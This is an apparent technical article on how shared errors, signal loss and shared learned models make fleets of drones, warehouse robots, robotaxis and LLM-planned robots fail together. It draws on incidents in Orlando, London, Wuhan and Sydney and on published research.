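| Data on the drones | File with the final flight paths not sent | New centre reached 498 of 500 drones |
| Geofence buffer | 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre | Company had cut the standard from 5 metres to 1 only 12 days earlier; the pilot's laptop still had the old value |
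| Probable cause | None yet | Pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site |

The wrong centre left the distances between planned positions unchanged, but it could still make drones collide because the drones on the ground did not move with the plan. According to Jordan, it caused the system to assign drones to the wrong flight paths, and several then crossed during takeoff. In a simplified example, ten drones stand in a row, 1 metre apart, and software gives each one the path that starts nearest to it, matching the closest pairs first. If someone enters the centre 5 metres too far to the right, the first five paths start above drones 6 to 10, which take them. Drones 1 to 5 get the other five paths, which start beyond the far end of the row, and have to pass the other drones to reach them. Sky Elements' software may match drones to paths differently.

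The rotation probably did more than the wrong centre to bring the show closer to the audience. If these two errors account for the whole 18 metres, the centre contributed at most 5 and the rotation at least 13. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 13 metres if the point is about 106 metres from the pivot. The old buffer value placed the fence another 4 metres out, but most of the fence's error came from the same data that misplaced the flight paths.

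The two drones lacked the new centre, a separate error that made them inconsistent with the rest. The crew also removed two drones before launch. If these were the same two, no drone flew with this mismatch, and the other errors caused the collisions.

Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify critical settings. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, told investigators that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through his checklist might have made the difference. Late trouble with five drones had used up time he could have spent finding the errors that affected every drone.

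### The same paths at different times

Drones with identical flight paths can still start at different times. On 15 August 2025, an operator was testing a swarm of 700 drones at the Royal Hospital Chelsea in London. Poor radio conditions caused 17 drones to miss the start command, and they started late after the operator sent a second one, according to a summary of minor investigations (AAIB, 2025). Sixteen drones collided and fell into the safety zone, and ten returned to their starting point. If no drone was in both groups, the late start affected 26 drones, at least nine of which had started on time.

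This account comes largely from the operator's own report, and the AAIB does not vouch for its accuracy. The incident is still a clear example of an incoherent error in timing, because each path was safe only if the other drones kept to the same clock. Repeating the command was probably worse than leaving the 17 drones on the ground. The operator planned to use an automatic start timer and a larger antenna in future.

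### How one late robot delays the others

Ground robots depart from their plans throughout a shift because wheels slip and people step into aisles. Planners for large fleets usually divide the floor into locations and time into steps, then search for paths on which no two robots occupy the same location at the same step or swap places between neighboring locations. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution*, note that such planners typically assume infinite acceleration and perfect execution. On a real floor, one disturbance can delay many robots, since each must wait for others at shared locations.

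Three robots are enough to show the effect. In this example, three short aisle segments, P, Q and R, form a ring, and each has room for one robot. A robot takes 10 seconds to drive through a segment. Robot 17 goes through P and then Q, robot 23 through Q and then R, and robot 31 through R and then P. Robots 17 and 23 start at time zero. Robot 31 enters R at 20 seconds, just as robot 23 is due to leave it.

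Now robot 23 stalls in Q for 15 seconds, so robot 17 has to wait in P. At 20 seconds robot 31 arrives on schedule, finds R empty and drives in. When robot 23 recovers at 25 seconds, it needs R, which robot 31 occupies. Robot 31 needs P, which robot 17 occupies, and robot 17 needs Q, which robot 23 occupies. All three are stuck until one backs out, although the original plan contained no deadlock and no robot has left its route.

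Robot 31 could have prevented this by waiting for robot 23 to pass through R first, as planned. All the robots would then have finished, though 15 seconds late.

| Robot | Route | Planned finish | Finish if robots keep the planned order | Finish if they enter any empty segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | P, then Q | 20 s | 35 s | Deadlock |
| 23 | Q, then R | 20 s | 35 s | Deadlock |
| 31 | R, then P | 40 s | 55 s | Deadlock |

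### Keeping the order when the times slip

An *action dependency graph* applies this remedy to a whole fleet. It treats the planned order of passage as binding and the planned times as estimates. Each node is one action of one robot, such as a move or a turn. One kind of edge links a robot's successive actions. The other kind links actions of different robots at a shared location and requires the first robot to finish before the second begins. Robots report each completed action, and the software releases an action only when the robots ahead have reported theirs. In the example, an edge from robot 23's exit from R to robot 31's entry would keep robot 31 out until robot 23 had reported leaving.

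*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that execution stays safe however late any robot is, as long as the delay is finite and the plan never puts two robots in one place, has two robots swap places, or has a ring of robots each move into the next one's place at once. A robot that breaks down for good never reports completion, so every robot scheduled behind it waits until somebody removes the broken robot or the fleet manager makes a new plan. The guarantee also fails if a robot reports an action as complete when it isn't.

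Robot arms that share a workspace need similar ordering. *VAMP-MR* (2026) notes that an arm that falls behind may collide with one that keeps to schedule. It describes a graph whose nodes are points along each arm's motion and whose edges make one arm clear a region before another enters. Building this graph takes a lot of computation because software must check the points on each arm's path against those of every other arm. The number of checks grows with the square of both the number of arms and the length of their paths.

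Another way to handle delay is to move robots in lockstep, so that none starts the next step until all have finished the current one, but Yan and colleagues point out that the whole fleet then moves at the pace of its slowest robot. A planner can also leave spare time between robots. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) notes that such plans become more conservative as the margin grows and generally can't cope with an occasional very long delay. In the three-robot example, a 10-second margin would have delayed robot 31's arrival at R until the 30-second mark. Robot 23 would have entered R by then, so the 15-second stall would not have caused a deadlock, but a stall of more than 20 seconds still would have.

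A fixed order can waste time too. If robot 31 left the ring after R and did not need P, it could safely go before robot 23. It would then finish on time, and the other two would each lose 5 more seconds. The total delay would be 40 seconds instead of 45. In the original example, the same swap causes the deadlock. Software that reorders robots must therefore check that the new graph contains no cycle, meaning no chain of waiting that leads back to its start.

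*OSDAG* (2026) measures how much rigid ordering slows robots in a related problem, where several robots divide the subtasks of a job. Making each robot follow a fixed task list, even when another of its tasks was ready, raised completion time from 15.2 to 22.7 seconds on one job and from 26.0 to 41.6 seconds on another. Some ordering was still necessary. When the researchers removed all dependencies between subtasks, every job failed because robots reached for the same object or acted out of turn.

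Yan and colleagues tried to reduce the time robots lose in traffic. They trained a model to predict when each action will actually finish, and used its predictions to choose paths and to reorder robots without creating a deadlock. In simulations with up to 300 robots, the improved planner reduced delays by up to 21%. On physical robots, the planner and reordering together cut total execution time by up to 15.3%. The graph still prevents collisions, so an inaccurate prediction should slow the robots down but not make them collide.

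A simpler change is to remove planned waits that the graph makes redundant, as *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) does, so that robots ahead of schedule can keep moving. This consistently shortened overall completion time in the paper's experiments. Each action also needs at most one dependency on another robot, which reduces the number of messages.

None of these methods corrects an error that all the robots share. The robots can pass through every junction in the right order even if the whole plan is 2 metres too far east.

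### A shared detour in Chicago

Robots can also get in each other's way because they all receive, or make, the same change of route. On 31 August 2026, several delivery robots from the company Coco blocked a Chicago sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports Coco's explanation that a deployment error made the robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day. The consequences seem to have been minor.

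In its statement, Coco did not say whether a central system sent the new routes or each robot computed its own from the same bad data. Either could have produced the cluster. A detour that is wide enough for one robot may be too narrow for ten, so a planner has to count how many robots it is sending along the same route.

### Checks that catch a wrong plan

The easiest check is to confirm that all robots have the same plan before any of them moves. Each robot computes a *hash* of its files, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of a file does, and sends it to the controller. The controller lets the robots start only if every hash matches the approved version. The files should include the origin, heading, fence and start time as well as the paths. In Orlando, this check could have exposed both the unsent file and the two drones that lacked the new centre. In London, the operator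 could have found out before takeoff which drones had no start time and left them on the ground, if the show was safe without them.

A warehouse can't stop all its robots for every map change. To reverse the direction of travel in aisle 4, the fleet manager could close the aisle, wait for it to empty, send out the new map, and reopen the aisle once all 50 robots have confirmed the new version. One unresponsive robot would keep the aisle closed, but that is better than two robots meeting head-on.

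Checking that all robots have the same version of the plan can't catch an error they all share, since 500 copies of a plan with the same wrong centre have identical hashes. Detecting such an error requires a position reference from outside the plan, such as a surveyed mark on the ground. One mark can reveal a shift, but not a rotation about the mark itself. With two marks 100 metres apart, a 7-degree rotation would produce a mismatch of 12 metres. A comparison accurate to 2 metres can detect rotations down to about 1 degree.

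Software could compare the average of the drones' own measured positions on the launch grid with the centre in the plan, and refuse to arm them if the two differ by more than a metre or so. This might well have caught the 5-metre error in Orlando if the drones' satellite positions were accurate enough. To catch the wrong heading, the software would also have needed to compare the direction of the grid's rows with the plan.

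That refusal is an example of a *plausibility limit*, which rejects values outside an expected range. A fleet manager could also refuse to place a route within a set distance of a walkway, or to send more than a few robots down one sidewalk at once. Limits on each robot can back up these checks, as a later section explains. But a range must be wide enough to allow normal work, so it also lets through wrong values that fall inside it. The fence setting in Orlando would probably have passed, because 5 metres had been the company's standard less than two weeks before. Comparing the laptop's settings with the current approved version would have been a better check for that error.

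Sky Elements says it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the show's parameters, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The second pilot's usefulness will depend on where that person gets the numbers, because two pilots who read the show's centre off the same laptop can both approve a wrong value. If one of them stands on the launch grid with a separate satellite receiver, that pilot has a good chance of catching a 5-metre error before takeoff.

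## What happens when a shared signal is lost and many robots stop at once

A robot can't follow even a correct plan if it can't receive the plan or can't tell where it is. The 50 warehouse robots get their orders over one wireless network, and if they find their positions from radio beacons on the ceiling, they share those beacons too. Either signal can fail while the fleet manager and every robot are working properly.

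A network can deliver an order late, which is *message delay*, or never deliver it, which is *packet loss* (packets are the small units in which networks carry data). Mannucci, Pallottino and Pecora (2019), in *Provably Safe Multi-Robot Coordination with Unreliable Communication*, list radio interference, weak signals, faulty hardware and congestion among the causes. In a *network partition*, the network splits into parts that can't reach each other. If the access point for the east half of the warehouse fails, the fleet manager loses contact with the robots there but can still direct those in the west. In a *loss of positioning*, a robot can no longer locate itself accurately. If its estimate is off by 3 metres, it can't follow orders safely even when they arrive on time.

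### How a late message leads to a stop

A robot can run a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the *timeout*, the robot enters its minimal risk condition by itself, because the fleet manager can't order a stop when its messages aren't getting through.

Until its brakes act, the robot keeps following a stale command. The distance it covers before it stands still is

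d = vt + v²/(2a),

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it starts to brake, and *a* its deceleration. At 2 metres a second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 1 metre. A delay of 0.1 seconds brings the total to 1.2 metres, and a delay of 0.5 seconds brings it to 2.0 metres. The timeout is part of the delay. A robot that waits for three missed half-second heartbeats, as in the earlier example, needs 4 metres.

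| Speed | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.75 m | 1.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.2 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.4 m | 6.0 m | 10.0 m |

An operator who can't shorten the delay can slow the robots down instead. A robot could slow to 1 metre per second after the first missed heartbeat and stop after the third, although on a poor network it would often slow down unnecessarily.

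The robot brakes by itself for anything its own sensors detect, so the delay matters most for hazards that only the fleet manager tracks, such as robot 23 approaching a junction from behind a rack.

The fleet manager can also use the timeout to work out when an unreachable robot has stopped. With a timeout of 1.5 seconds and 1 second of braking, a robot should have stopped 2.5 seconds after it last received a message from the fleet manager. This works only if the fleet manager stops sending messages to robots that have stopped replying. Otherwise, if the network is losing only the robot's replies, heartbeats would still reach the robot and it would keep driving.

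### Coordinating robots over an unreliable link

Mannucci and colleagues designed a central coordinator that accounts for a bad network. It identifies *critical sections*, the stretches of path where two robots could collide because the areas they sweep through overlap, and sets which robot goes first through each one. It then sends every robot a *critical point*, the farthest place on its path it may drive to for now, and updates these points at regular intervals.

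Lost messages are most dangerous when the coordinator reverses the order in which two robots cross a junction. Suppose robot 17 was due to cross before robot 23, and the coordinator now puts robot 23 first. It sends robot 17 a nearer stopping point and robot 23 a farther one. If only robot 23 gets its message, both robots drive into the junction.

The coordinator therefore reverses an order of passage only if the robot that loses priority could still stop in time, even if it has accelerated as hard as it can since its last report and messages take the longest possible time in both directions. In the harder of two simulated tests, the coordinator's cycle lasted 1 second and a message could take 2 seconds each way, so about 5 seconds could pass between a robot's report and its response to the coordinator. At the simulated top speed of 4 metres a second, a robot would travel 20 metres in that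 time and nearly 3 more while braking. On a slow network, the coordinator must therefore settle the order of passage early.

Mannucci and colleagues prove that robots will not collide with one another, even if one stops or slows down unexpectedly, as long as messages may be late but are never lost. The proof also requires that the delay has a known upper limit, that robots stay within the strip of floor their paths cover, and that no path starts or ends inside a critical section. The coordinator must hear from every robot at least once per cycle. Robots also need their own sensors for people and unexpected objects, because the method prevents only collisions between robots.

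If packets can go missing, the guarantee becomes a limit on probability. The coordinator sends *N* identical copies of each message, with

N ≥ log(1 − p) / log η,

where η is the chance of losing one packet and *p* the desired chance that at least one copy arrives. If the network loses a fifth of its packets and *p* is 0.99, the formula gives 2.9, so the coordinator sends three copies. The dangerous case, in which the robot that gains priority gets its message and the other does not, then has a probability of at most *p*(1 − *p*), or about 1%.

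The first test used fixed delays of up to 2 seconds and no losses. An older algorithm that assumed perfect communication led to collisions, and the new one did not. The second test used random delays and 20% packet loss on two maps. The results below are collisions per critical section crossed. The permitted violation rate is the chance that at least one of the two messages needed for a reversal fails to arrive, and the formula gives the number of copies.

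| Permitted violation rate | Copies sent | Upper limit on collisions | Measured on map 1 | Measured on map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 0.99% | 0.038% | 0.049% |
| 10% | 2 | 4.9% | 0.031% | 0.044% |

The measured rates are far below the limits but would still be too high for most warehouses. At 10,000 crossings a day, there would be three to five collisions daily. The simulated network was deliberately bad, and using a better network or sending more copies should reduce the rate. But copies use bandwidth, so doubling them halves the number of robots the network can support.

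Extra copies may also help less than the formula suggests, because it treats each packet loss as independent and a burst of interference can destroy all three copies. An alternative is for robot 17 to confirm its new stopping point before robot 23 gets permission to go. Mannucci and colleagues decided against such acknowledgements because a single missing one could make the set of orders inconsistent, and handling that would complicate the algorithm. For heavy robots, the extra complexity may well be worth it. The only hardware evidence is a preliminary test with two robots.

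The proof does not cover a complete outage, because the delay then has no limit. The critical points should still help, because a robot that receives no further messages would drive to its last permitted point and wait there. The main danger would be an outage that starts halfway through a reversal.

### Why a stop can be safe for one robot but not for a hundred

If one warehouse robot stops in an aisle, the fleet manager sends the others around it and a technician collects it. If all 50 robots stop, there may be no way around them. Some will be in junctions or in front of doors, where they may block the technicians who come to move them.

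Robots can also run into each other as they stop. Suppose an empty robot and a heavily loaded one drive in line at 2 metres a second. The empty one stops within 1 metre, but the loaded one brakes half as hard and needs 2 metres. If the loaded robot is behind and its timeout ends a second later, it travels 3 metres farther than the one in front. If the gap between them is smaller than that, only the loaded robot's own obstacle sensor can prevent a collision. On a public road, the vehicle behind may have a human driver who doesn't expect a car to stop in a moving lane.

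Recovery gets slower too. Suppose *n* stopped vehicles wait for *c* crews, and a crew needs *s* minutes for each vehicle. If *n* is a multiple of *c*, the total waiting time is *sn*(*n*/*c* + 1)/2. With ten crews and 20 minutes per vehicle, a single stopped vehicle waits 20 minutes. A hundred wait 110 minutes on average, and the last ones wait 200. The total time vehicles spend standing in traffic is therefore 550 times as long for a hundred vehicles as for one, even if the jam doesn't slow the crews down.

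김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports that Chinese media drew a similar conclusion from an outage in Wuhan. They argued that a safety stop may be right for one car but creates a new risk for a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop at once.

### The Apollo Go outage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, reports that calls to the traffic police began at around 8:57 p.m. Videos showed other drivers steering around cars with flashing hazard lights. Early the next morning, the police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said that all passengers had got out and nobody was hurt.

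In a video cited by Reuters in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, a traffic officer said the doors could open, but some passengers stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that a Mr Lu's car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. He could not get through on the SOS button, and calls from the rear screen kept disconnecting. At around 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he didn't dare to get out until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at around 11. Another passenger's car showed a message that staff would arrive within 5 minutes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). After 10 minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, and walked away.

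At least one of the stopped vehicles, Mr Lu's car, could still drive to the shoulder later that evening. Whether it could have done so when it first stopped depends on what had failed. It may have moved only because a connection had come back.

Reports disagree about how many cars stopped. The traffic officer said 100 or more. A commentary published in July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100, and 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives only "dozens". Reports also disagree about the size of the Wuhan fleet, which was about 400 cars according to 星岛头条 and more than 1,000 according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If 100 cars stopped, that was about a quarter of the fleet by the first figure and less than a tenth by the second.

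Accounts of collisions conflict too. The July commentary mentions several rear-end collisions in which cars could not avoid the stopped robotaxis, and 김 reports such collisions as well. Infobae's news agency report, *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), says there were no accidents. The police statement rules out injuries but not damage to vehicles.

The cause remains unsettled. HK01 reports that customer service staff blamed the network, while an unnamed industry source thought an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check. The source compared the case with Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco in December 2025, which a later section covers. The July commentary states as fact, without citing an investigation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy and stopped them where they were.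 According to FintecDaily, Apollo Go had not published the cause or its fixes as of 5 September.

These accounts may describe parts of the same event, since a lost link can trigger a self-check, but the distinction still matters for prevention. A second mobile network might have kept the cars moving if the first one failed, but it would not have helped if the cloud servers failed or if every car ran the same faulty software. The cars shared an operator and a support service, and probably a cloud platform and a software version. Wuhan is much better evidence of how a simultaneous stop affects a city than of what causes one.

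### Permits and the new Chinese standard

Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan the next day. 星岛头条, citing Bloomberg, reported that in April three government bodies told officials from cities with robotaxis to carry out a full review, and that China stopped issuing new permits. Companies could not add vehicles, start new trials or expand to new cities.

Both restrictions have since eased. The safety review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities had gradually begun issuing permits again, according to Infobae, which also cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources. 星岛头条's *内地据报重新发放自动驾驶营运许可 百度或恢复武汉运作* (2026) reports that one of the first went to Momenta for a pilot service in Shenzhen. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on 3 August that people in Wuhan could again order cars in three districts. A month later, FintecDaily described a partial return to the suburbs, with long waits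 and no available cars in one of the districts.

China also has a new mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721—2026. The authorities approved it on 30 July 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to 法治日报's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It covers Level 3 cars, which need a driver ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need none within their operating conditions. The July commentary describes a version completed on 16 June. That version requires the car's onboard system, not remote staff, to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. TechNode confirms that the final text is public and covers remote assistance, but does not give the wording of the rule.

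Work on the standard began before the Wuhan outage. Drafting started in 2025, and Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) described a February draft that already covered moving a car out of traffic before it stops. The outage may have influenced later drafts, but the published accounts don't establish that. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists one of Baidu's Apollo companies among the drafters.

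The final standard also addresses where a car should stop. According to 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, one of the standard's drafters told the news agency Xinhua that a Level 4 car's minimal risk strategy should bring it to a stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A car that stops in the middle lane of an elevated road would not meet that aim. But the aim applies to each car separately, and a hundred cars that each look for a safe area may all choose the same one.

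### The drones over Sydney Harbour

Even a controlled drone landing is safe only if the space below is clear. On 25 May 2026, a Vivid Sydney festival show with up to 1,000 drones began over Cockle Bay at 7:30 p.m. The operator, Skymagic, lost 89 drones. ATSB (2026), Australia's transport accident investigator, recorded collisions with water and ground, but no injuries.

Skymagic blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after takeoff, according to Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. Skymagic said the change made some drones' positions less accurate, and those drones began failsafe landings. The pilots then ordered the whole fleet to stop in the air, assessed the problem, and sent the unaffected drones home. If this account is right, some radio contact remained, because the stop and return commands got through.

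The operator gave this explanation, and the ATSB has not yet confirmed it. The agency classes the accident partly as a data link event, which is consistent with a radio problem but is not a finding about the cause. It expected to complete its report in the fourth quarter of 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early October.

If a ground station sends drones corrections to their satellite positions by radio, a radio fault can cut off those corrections. Position errors can then grow from centimetres to metres, which is too much for drones in close formation. Skymagic has not said publicly whether this happened.

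People on the ground also dispute how well the safety area worked. Skymagic said no drone crossed the show's safety boundary, and the organisers knew of none that landed outside the exclusion zone. But a harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* thought the drones were well outside their flying area, and said one fell within metres of people he was with. Another saw drones hit the marina wharf and nearly hit workers. The ATSB should be able to settle this from the flight logs.

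The show used several minimal risk conditions in turn. Drones with doubtful positions landed, while the others hovered and then returned. Hovering gave the pilots time to think but used up battery. In *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not*, Tomlin (2026) quotes a witness who saw the drones freeze for about five minutes, nearly half the length of the 12-minute show. Tomlin adds that about 100 of the drones reportedly carried pyrotechnics, which would make a landing in the wrong place more dangerous.

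*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Cockerill, 2026) presents an argument by researchers Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts that an autonomous aircraft needs to find possible landing places, choose the one with the least risk, and reach it despite the fault. For a thousand show drones, it would be simpler to keep enough empty space under the whole formation, since a drone whose position is uncertain would struggle to choose a safe landing place.

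### Alternatives to stopping on the spot

A robot that loses contact can continue on its own for a limited time. For example, it could finish the stretch of aisle it has already reserved and pull over after the next junction. This requires reliable position data and onboard obstacle detection. Permission to continue should expire because the robot's information can become outdated during an outage, such as when a technician closes an aisle and the message never arrives. The fleet manager can also no longer treat a silent robot as stopped, so both need to have the robot's destination stored before contact is lost.

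*Staggered stops* give robots different timeouts. Suppose each robot picks a random timeout between 2 and 12 seconds. A 4-second outage then stops about 10 of the 50 robots instead of all of them. At 2 metres a second, the others drive 8 metres without contact. In a longer outage, a robot with a 12-second timeout would drive 24 metres and take 1 more metre to brake, so it needs 25 metres of reserved route ahead. An outage longer than 12 seconds still stops all 50 robots, and the only gain is that they don't all brake at once.

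*Reserved refuge places* keep stopped robots from blocking routes. The fleet manager assigns each robot a place where it can wait without obstructing others, and updates the assignment as the robot moves. It has to do this before the network fails, because the robots can't coordinate which robot takes which place without it. With only 30 places for 50 robots, 20 will stop in the aisles. The site therefore has to set aside enough floor space for every robot or run fewer robots at a time.

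A second link could be a simple radio channel that carries only commands to stop, continue or go to a refuge. Like a standby server, it helps only against failures that don't also affect the first link.

| Remedy | Wuhan, if the cars lost contact with the cloud | Sydney, if positions became inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing locally | Could have taken cars out of the traffic lanes | Unsafe for drones with doubtful positions |
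| Staggered stops | Useful only if contact returned quickly | Little use, since affected drones had to land soon |
| Reserved refuge places | Useful where a shoulder or exit was within reach | Clear space below each drone would protect people |
| A second link | Useful if the network failed, but not if the servers did | Useful only if it carried position corrections |

For ground robots, the best default looks like having each robot drive to a reserved refuge under local control, or stop where it is if it has lost its position. A second communication link would mainly help afterwards, when someone has to decide which robots to move first. If all 50 robots restart as soon as the network returns, they may be following orders from before the outage. The fleet manager should therefore collect their positions first, then release them in small groups, starting with any that block a door or a junction.

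## When one learned model decides for several robots

When one learned model makes the decisions for several robots, they can still go wrong together even if the network works and the map is correct. The model learns its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer, so nobody can find the situations it handles badly by reading through it. Those situations mostly show up in tests or in use.

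### Joint and copied policies as formulas

Let *oᵢ* be the observation of robot *i*, *aᵢ* its action, and π the learned model. For *n* robots, a joint policy computes

(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) = π(*o*₁, …, *oₙ*),

while a copied policy computes, separately on each robot,

*aᵢ* = π(*oᵢ*).

Under a joint policy, every action can depend on every observation. Suppose three arms share a cell, and a slipped encoder makes arm 1 report an elbow angle 20 degrees off. The network treats the space beside arm 2 as free and moves arm 2 into arm 1, even though all of arm 2's own sensors are correct. In RoboBallet's simulated cell of eight arms, one wrong observation could in principle change all 56 joint speeds.

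A designer can limit how far an error spreads by computing each arm's action only from observations of that arm and the neighbours it could collide with. The controller also needs a rule for handling missing observations, because a network trained only on complete sets of observations may output almost anything when one is missing.

When each robot runs its own copy of a policy, a wrong reading on robot 1 directly changes only robot 1's action. It can affect the other robots only through what robot 1 then does or reports. The copies can still fail together, because similar inputs produce similar mistakes.

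### Ten copies in the same situation

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of situations. If ten robots in the same situation ran ten models that failed independently at this rate, the probability that all ten failed would be *p*¹⁰. If they ran copies of one model, it would be *p*, because a situation that makes one copy fail makes the others fail too. At *p* = 1%, the probability is 1 in 100 for the copies and 1 in 10²⁰ for the independent models. The beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause, is close to 1 for the copies.

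Real robots never receive identical inputs, since each one has a slightly different view. Let θ be the chance that a copy fails in a given situation, allowing for these small differences. The chance that all ten fail is the average of θ¹⁰ over all situations, which is never smaller than the tenth power of the average θ, the chance if failures were independent. For example, let θ be 90% in one situation out of 100 and 0.1% in the others. The average failure rate is still about 1%, and all ten copies fail together about 0.35% of the time. In this example, the different views make joint failure about a third as likely as it would be with identical inputs, but the failures are still far from independent.

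Robots running copies of one model fail as often on average as robots running unrelated models, but they fail together. If each model fails in 1% of situations, at least one of ten robots fails in 9.6% of situations when their models are unrelated, compared with 1% when the models are identical. Copies are therefore the better choice when a single failure is enough to cause the harm, such as hitting a person, but the worse choice when the harm comes from many robots failing at once, as with the stopped taxis in Wuhan.

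Robots that share a model can fail one after another or all at once, depending on the cause. If a supplier starts wrapping pallets in reflective film that confuses the obstacle detector, the warehouse's robots will reach those pallets one after another. After the first failure, the fleet manager can close the aisle before the next robot arrives. But if low sun through the loading doors confuses the same detector, every robot near the doors encounters the problem in the same minute.

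### One policy for five humanoids

Peng and colleagues train a single controller for humanoid robots from different makers, using a method that could pass a flaw from one robot to another. They first train a general model on five simulated robots, then make a copy for each robot and train it further on that robot alone. The general model then learns to imitate all the specialised copies, and the cycle repeats until it stops improving.

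Training ran in 4,096 parallel simulations. The tests measured how closely each robot followed commands for speed, turning, height and lean, but not how often different robots fail in the same situation. That figure would matter most to a buyer who wants diversity. Training gives all five robots the same weights, which is some reason to expect the figure to be high.

### Data that reaches the wrong robot

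A shared model can work correctly but use data from the wrong robot. Suppose a technician accidentally swaps the data cables of arms 1 and 2. The joint policy then computes a good action for arm 2's position and sends it to arm 1. Every value is within its normal range, so a plausibility limit won't catch the mistake. A similar fault occurs in software agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, when a task goes to the wrong agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes this fault among those it deliberately introduced into five agent systems.

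A command can also reach the wrong joint. The controller by Peng and colleagues always outputs 32 numbers, but the robots have 19 to 29 joints. A table for each type of robot assigns each joint a fixed place in the output and leaves the other places unused. An operator who loaded the wrong table could send a hip command to another joint, even though the network had no fault.

A short test at start-up could find both errors. The software moves one joint of one robot by a few degrees and checks that only the correct reading changes. During operation, it can keep comparing each robot's commanded movement with the movement that robot reports.

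### Plans from a language model

A language model is a neural network that has been trained on large amounts of text and can continue or answer text it is given. Used as a planner, it can turn a request such as "clear aisle 4 before the delivery" into a list of tasks for named robots. Each robot's own software, called the executor, then carries out that robot's tasks.

The model may produce a plan that the robots can't carry out, such as one that assigns a heavy shelf to a robot that can't lift it. The robot then usually rejects the task or stops. An unsafe plan can be harder to notice because each task in it may be valid. For example, two robots may each be able to drive into an aisle, but it is dangerous to send them in from opposite ends while a technician is working there. The software that executes each robot's tasks doesn't have enough information to detect this danger.

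Language models may fabricate answers, lose track of a long task, misstate their confidence, or respond differently to a small change of wording, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. Long plans are particularly difficult because early errors compound over the later steps. Vague language adds to the risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of one agent telling another to "set the counter". The second agent may set the wrong counter or the wrong value, and the paper warns that a language model may invent the missing detail. In a warehouse with two doors, a robot told to "move it to the rack by the door" could likewise choose the wrong rack.

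An executor that follows instructions strictly can make a bad plan worse. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) tested three systems of software agents by causing 15 types of fault. Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) reports that under one fault, called Blind Trust, agents based on GPT-5 had a robustness score of 6.3%, against 70.6% for those based on the older DeepSeek-V3. The summary attributes the difference to GPT-5's stricter compliance with instructions. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a reason to test executors with bad plans as well as good ones.

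*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of software agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. In one group of 59 runs, a manager assembled a team of agents, and about a fifth of these runs went wrong at the outset because the manager garbled the task or substituted another when passing it to the team. A language model classified the runs, and its agreement with human readers was not checked, so the exact shares are uncertain.

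The most useful defence is probably an ordinary program between the planner and the robots. It would accept only structured orders, with a robot number, a place and a time, and check the whole plan against the map, the aisle reservations and the list of people on the floor. Qin and colleagues describe a suitable record for each robot ability, including the conditions that must hold before it starts and the resources it needs. The program could then reject the plan for the heavy shelf before any robot moved.

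Rejecting a plan is not enough, because the planner may repeat the mistake. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a response followed in 34 cases, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the wrong information. A typical new plan changed the next action but still relied on the wrong information that had caused the trouble. A rejection should therefore include the reason and the correct fact, such as "aisle 4 is closed because a person is inside", and the system should pass the problem to a person after a set number of repeated attempts.

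### What lost and altered messages did to software agents

Wang and colleagues also cite *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on messages between agents. Across 29,000 runs, 21% of failures gave no immediate sign, and teams with a "flat" layout still completed 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% for two other layouts.

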